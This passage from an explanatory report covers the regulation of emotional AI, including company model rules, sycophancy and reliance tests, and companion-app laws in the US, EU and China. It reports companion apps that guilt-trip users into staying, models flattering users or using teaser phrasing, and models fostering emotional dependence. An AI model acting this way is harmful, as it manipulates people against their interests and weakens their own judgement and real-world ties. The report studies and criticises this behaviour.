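Two papers from 2012 illustrate the disagreement over whether to build emotional machines at all. *Red-Pill Robots Only, Please*, by Selmer Bringsjord and Micah Clark, takes its name from the pill in *The Matrix* that frees people from a comfortable illusion. The other paper, by Scheutz, who had warned about one-sided bonds with robots, describes an "affect dilemma". Cowie cites it to support the point that machines without emotional skills also cause distress. A rule banning all emotional expression by machines would therefore have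 drawbacks, and Klein's frustrated players might have been worse off under it.

The most formal proposals come from the IEEE, a professional engineering association that also publishes technical standards. Its general guide to AI ethics, *Ethically Aligned Design*, included a chapter on affective computing. In June 2024, after five years of work, the IEEE published the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014). "Emulated empathy" means much the same as simulated empathy.

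According to the IEEE, the standard covers systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. This description does not mention biometric data, so it would include an assistant that infers grief from a typed message. The emotion-recognition rules in the EU's AI Act do not cover such an assistant. The standard aims to promote human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. It also gives guidance on taking systems out of service, which Bickmore and Picard addressed only briefly when they discussed weaning users off Laura.

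In February 2026, about thirty years after Picard's report, the IEEE approved IEEE 7014.1, an extension of IEEE 7014 for general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or empathic partners. Millions of people were already using such products. The extension is a "recommended practice", the IEEE's term for a document that advises developers but doesn't set requirements. IEEE 7014 and its extension are both voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but a regulator or large customer could still use them to demand something more specific than "ethical design".

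### What companies have taken up

The table lists the main proposals. "Unclear" means that major products may or may not follow the proposal.

| Proposal | Year | Test by its proposers | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show users the emotion inferred | 1995 | None reported | Unclear |
| Avoid "I" and hints of a self | 1999 | Used in Klein's program, without a comparison | Assistants say "I"; some companion apps have claimed feelings |
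| Display the machine's abilities and limits | 1999 | None reported | Partial: some notices that a character is not a real person |
| Give users control over sensing and influence | 2000 | Built into a music player, without a comparison | Partial: ChatGPT users could delete saved notes |
| Offer an ethical contract | 2004 | Questionnaire with 64 people | Privacy policies are common; specific promises about emotions are unclear |
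| State roles and check in regularly | 2005 | Laura was open about her limits, without a comparison | Partial: some alerts about time spent |
| Educate users about agents | 2005 | None reported | Unclear |
| Avoid deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users | 2010 | None reported | Not binding; compliance unclear |
| Follow the IEEE standard on emulated empathy | 2024 | Unclear | Voluntary; uptake unclear |

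Cost is a poor explanation for why companies leave out most of these safeguards. Klein's program needed only a few dialog boxes, and adding a sentence to tell users what an app cannot do costs almost nothing. Showing people their inferred emotions would be more expensive because the company would be accountable for every wrong label. In a voice product, the display would also be evidence that the company was inferring emotions from biometric data, which could bring it under the EU's stricter rules.

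Fear of losing engagement is a better explanation. A company whose companion says goodbye politely loses the extra minute or so of use that De Freitas and colleagues measured. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found a moderately friendly model the most engaging, so a company that made its model more reserved could expect less use. The wellness app Flourish uses no manipulative farewells, but the audit could not show whether other companies could avoid them without losing income.

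Users' early preferences are a poor guide to their later ones, since the appeal of Kirk and colleagues' friendly models faded within a month. This weakens another argument companies can make, that the ratings for sycophantic advice or the protests over GPT-4o show users prefer things as they are.

The evidence for the safeguards was also weak. The only support a product manager could have found in this early work was one questionnaire, in which a contract made people no more willing to use a system. The researchers did not compare the same product with and without a safeguard to measure differences in dependence, spending or bad decisions. This gap may do more to explain why companies did not adopt the safeguards than to excuse them, because companies with millions of users could have run such comparisons themselves.

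Most of the proposals, such as contracts, labels and lessons, also inform users without changing how the model behaves, so a model that flatters users would continue to do so. Rules against unwanted influence or false claims to have feelings would change its behaviour, but developers would have to train models to follow them and accept any loss of engagement.

Klein wanted researchers to explore the effects of programs like his as fully as possible before they came into wide use. He wrote that designers should take extreme care with machines that simulate human behaviour, and that sometimes they should not build them at all. He did not list these cases, but toys that soothe children were among his main worries. Most of the other safeguards would do little for small children, who cannot read a contract or make much sense of a notice about a machine's limits.

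## Company rules and laws on emotional influence

Early affective computing researchers could only recommend restraint. Several AI companies now have written rules about flattery and dependence, and a few governments have passed laws on companion apps. On 29 October 2026, for example, OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec, the rules it wants its models to follow, and updated ChatGPT to flatter users less. Companies can change their own rules at any time. The laws are harder to change, but most of them regulate something other than manipulation.

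### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI built the new Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

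*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which fairly describes the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI also rejects the opposite fault, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but the decision stays with him. Baumann and Döring's test, that a system should do nothing its users cannot endorse, required somebody to guess what a person would endorse, whereas OpenAI wants the model to raise the matter and let the person answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help in hard cases.

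OpenAI added its main rule on dependence to its Model Spec in October 2025, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The section, called "Respect real-world ties", discourages language that could isolate people or make them rely on the model emotionally, even if they think of it as a companion. It has "root" authority, so neither users nor the developers who build products on OpenAI's models can switch it off, whereas most of the Spec consists of defaults they can change. Mowshowitz compared the 2026 edition with its predecessor and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. In August 2026, OpenAI also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, an idea Klein discussed in 1999.

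OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to designing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user.

Anthropic's equivalent document relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. They want it to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people go back to because the friendship is good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code but doesn't want to learn programming. Claude can give emotional support, but should also care whether the person has other support. Businesses may give Claude a different name and personality, but may not have it manipulate users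 against their interests, for instance by exploiting their emotions.

Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the writing of Claude's constitution, told Axios that saying something hard to hear can show care if it isn't harsh (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). In its research on emotional conversations, Anthropic also wrote that it wants to avoid AIs exploiting people's emotions for engagement or revenue, whether because of their training or their makers' business incentives. This aim covers both unintended and deliberate manipulation.

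Companion apps sell much of what these documents try to limit. Replika has long advertised a companion that is "always on your side", a promise that fits poorly with honest advice. In October 2025, Character.AI announced its most drastic restriction, which would end open-ended chats with its characters for people under 18 by 25 November. The age limit does not restrict how the characters treat adults.

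The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic affect a companion app only if it runs on one of their models, and many apps use their own models or freely available ones. Even developers who use OpenAI's models had broad latitude under its *Model Spec* (2025), on the theory that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. An app that refuses too much may well lose users to competitors, but one that is too affectionate is less likely to, since people find friendly models more engaging, at least at first.

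### What the models do

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In March 2026, for example, it reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing in ChatGPT, such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases resemble the "one more thing" message that kept people talking in De Freitas's experiment. OpenAI did not explain how ChatGPT came to use them.

OpenAI's October 2026 update on flattery covered signed-out users and people on the free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. OpenAI published no figures with the notice, so it is unclear whether those subscribers already had a less flattering model or had to wait for one.

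OpenAI has published more about emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, the company uses the term for signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

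The test consists of difficult conversations, and an automated grader judges whether each reply follows OpenAI's guidelines, for instance by encouraging contact with other people. The earlier version of GPT-5 passed about 50% of the time, and the updated version passed 97% of the time. On a separate set of difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated version than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed, so what counts as an undesirable reply is somewhat uncertain.

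The jump from 50% to 97% overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and almost any different model will look better on a test made of one model's failures. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It estimated that replies that fell short dropped by about 80% in real conversations, which is still a large improvement, but the company wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and measured the results itself.

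The test also measures the model's replies rather than what happens to the user. A model can pass by suggesting that someone call a friend, even if the person always ignores the suggestion. The chatbot in Fang and colleagues' trial regularly recommended human contact, but its heavy users still ended up lonelier.

Anthropic has tested for sycophancy more than for reliance. In 2026, it studied 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance about their lives, more than three-quarters of them about health, careers, relationships or money. Sycophancy was most common in advice about relationships, so the company wrote artificial training conversations based on the situations that had produced it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship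 questions. Sycophancy also fell on other subjects.

Anthropic's models did worse in an earlier test, in December 2025, when the company had newer models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had already been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic saw a trade-off between correcting course and warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which some users found excessive. The test was deliberately hard, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently just written, but real users face the same situation in long conversations.

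Outside tests are rarer. Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published one in 2025 called INTIMA, which consists of 368 prompts based on how people talk to AI companions. They tested four models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. All four gave replies that encouraged companionship much more often than replies that maintained boundaries. No comparable public results exist for most companion apps, although their users are the most likely to send such messages.

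### A goodbye in California and New York

Suppose a man says good night to his companion app, and it replies, "Fine. I'll just sit here in the dark, then." He feels guilty, stays for another twenty minutes and is tired at work the next day. De Freitas's audit found replies like this on several popular apps, and whether they break any rule depends on where the user lives.

Four rules now in force might apply to him.

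| Rule | Applies since | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone injured by a breach can sue | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, companion law | November 2025 | State attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
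| EU AI Act, duty to disclose | August 2026 | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* on 13 October 2025. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it might cover a general assistant even if nobody markets it as a friend. Most people who use AI for emotional support use a general assistant. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists customer service and business operations among the exclusions, so the law exempts Picard's sympathetic service agent that soothes a customer without fixing anything.

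According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the law applies to anyone who makes the chatbot available in California, not only its developer. These operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that it is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

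None of this protects the man, who knew the app was an AI companion when he downloaded it and is neither suicidal nor a minor. Even if he were 15, the reply would be legal under this law as long as the break reminders appeared on time. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep companions from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that provision, the one that came closest to addressing emotional manipulation, before the bill passed.

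According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 243 lets people sue only if they are injured because an operator failed to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says this right to sue has drawn attention because the claims could become very large. The right gives companies a strong reason to write a good suicide procedure, but no additional reason to let people end a conversation without pressure to stay. Another bill, SB 300, would amend the section that contains these duties. LegiScan's *CA SB300* records that an Assembly committee approved it on 1 July 2026 and sent it to the appropriations committee.

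If the man lived in Buffalo, New York law would require the app to tell him that he was not communicating with a human, at the start of the conversation and every three hours after that. The requirement covers adults as well as children, including those who already know. Operators must also detect suicidal messages and refer the user to a crisis service. The reply about sitting in the dark, which took twenty minutes of his time, is also legal in New York, and the next reminder might be two hours away.

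New York's definition of a companion is narrower than California's. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these features with "and", a company could argue that the law doesn't cover an app that never asks unprompted questions about feelings. Such an app could still make users feel guilty for leaving to go to bed.

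### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

If the man lives in Lyon, the reply probably counts as a manipulative technique, and he did stay longer than he had meant to. It is harder to argue that a remark he could see through left him unable to decide, and harder still to show significant harm, because one tired morning isn't enough. His case would be much stronger if the app did this every night for a year and he lost his job, since the Act's recitals include harm that accumulates over time. An investigator would then need a year of private conversations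 and some way to show that they had caused the harm. Nobody has yet found a good way to prove that link, even in the cases that ended in court.

The Act also contains elements of both accounts of manipulation. The word "purposefully" suggests that manipulation must be intended, but the ban covers techniques with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and under the recitals the company need not have intended any harm. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers a possessive reply that emerged from preference training. The European Commission's guidelines lean towards the wider reading, under which a system that learned to manipulate during training may be covered. Until a court decides, a company's best defence is probably evidence that it looked for such behaviour and tried to remove it.

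A second ban, with the same requirement of significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list loneliness or grief, although these may affect how well a chatbot can guilt-trip a user who says goodbye more than age does.

General consumer law may cover the man's case more easily. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids undue influence on consumers' decisions and does not require significant harm. In the Commission's view, these decisions include whether to keep using an online service. The companion would then be in the same category as a website that makes cancelling a subscription needlessly difficult, though a regulator would still have to bring the case.

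The AI Act requires disclosure for AI systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. A companion app clearly labeled as an AI may therefore not have to notify its adult users in the EU, and the same may be true in California.

### China's draft and the right to leave

The clearest rule against the reply is in draft measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 27 December 2025. The measures cover services that simulate human personality and interact with people emotionally. A final text may differ from the draft provisions described here.

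Under the draft, a provider of emotional companionship must make it easy to leave and must not obstruct users who try. The service must stop promptly when a user asks it to, whether with a button or in words. This would cover a user in China who says good night to a companion, and nobody would have to prove that the user was harmed or that the company intended harm. The draft also forbids providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and from using emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions. After two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to take a break. Larger services would need security assessments.

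Most of the draft is more intrusive than the rule about leaving. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when either became extreme. If a user talked openly about suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. This might save lives, but it requires a company to monitor how its users feel, which Picard's critics objected to in 2003. The EU has moved in nearly the opposite direction by restricting emotion recognition from biometric data. The draft also subjects companions to China's broader rules on political content, so users would have reason to be careful about what they confide.

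### Regulators with older powers

Some of the firmest action so far has relied on data protection law rather than rules on manipulation. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was worried about children and emotionally fragile people because the app set out to influence their mood. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for processing personal data without a legal basis, having an inadequate privacy policy and lacking effective age checks.

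The order took effect at once and required no proof that anyone had been manipulated, which shows how quickly an older law can work. But the case gives other companies limited guidance on emotional manipulation. A companion app with a lawful basis for processing data, a clear privacy policy and a reliable age check could satisfy every point in the decision and still make adults feel guilty for leaving.

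The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm, particularly to children and teenagers. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the orders created no new duties. The answers are valuable because the companies hold usage records and test results that outside researchers lack.

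The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which gives published company rules a little legal weight. A firm that promised never to exploit users' feelings and then did could face a charge of deception. Such a charge would be harder to bring against OpenAI, which has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A companion-app maker that promises nothing about emotional influence is even less exposed to such a charge, which unfortunately gives companies a reason not to make promises.

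### Telling people what they already know

California, New York and the EU all rely on disclosure, and legislators have some good reasons to like it. A notice is cheap, it leaves adults free to keep talking, and a regulator can check for it by opening the app. Some people need it. A small child may not understand what a chatbot is, someone with dementia may forget, and a realistic voice on the telephone can fool almost anyone for a few minutes. People are also entitled to know whether they are dealing with a person, even if knowing doesn't change what they do.

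A notice that the user is talking to an AI is a weak defence against emotional influence, because hardly any adult users of companion apps think they are talking to a person. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling sycophantic advice as AI-generated did not make it detectably less influential.

New York's reminders that a chatbot is not human might hurt some users. Someone who opens the app at three in the morning because nobody else is awake may not benefit from being told again that they aren't talking to a person. This is conjecture, and the reminders could instead help, even if nobody learns anything from the words, because any interruption gives people a moment to notice the time.

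A notice could give users information they lack. Warning people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, or that a particular reply was manipulative, had real effects in the experiments that tested it. Lawmakers could require a companion app to state that its maker earns more when conversations last longer, or that the app adjusts its characters to bring people back. No rule in force requires this, and such a notice would be much harder to write into law than "this is an AI", because the right wording depends on how each company makes money and trains its models.

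### What adults may choose

One objection to stricter rules is that adults should decide for themselves. Few governments try to stop people from buying lottery tickets or spending whole weekends on romance novels. The average user in Fang's trial showed little sign of dependence, so a rule designed for a small number of very attached people would also restrict everyone else, including users for whom an affectionate companion is a harmless pleasure. When Replika and OpenAI took away something users loved, the removal itself caused some of the distress.

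Protecting children is easier than protecting adults, but still difficult. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it might amount to a complete ban for young people. About two weeks later, after lawsuits and public criticism, Character.AI went further than the state had and announced its own ban on open-ended chats for minors.

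The argument from freedom depends on adults having chosen the influence, but participants in *AI Watchdog* rarely noticed the chatbot's tactics. The argument is even weaker for the man saying good night. He had chosen to go to bed, and the app tried to change his mind by making him feel guilty. A rule that companion apps must let people leave would not take away anything he wanted.

Some people want a clingy character, as part of a role-play or because they find it funny. The law could let them ask for one in advance, as ChatGPT's users can already adjust its warmth in the settings. A companion could also follow OpenAI's approach to the angry email by pointing out that its user has stayed up past two every night this week, then letting him decide whether to go to bed.

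Such a rule would take fairly few resources to enforce, because a regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit every month without reading anyone's private conversations. Subtle cases would be harder to judge. For example, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is an effective way to delay people, but a considerate companion might also use it to begin a reminder to take medication.
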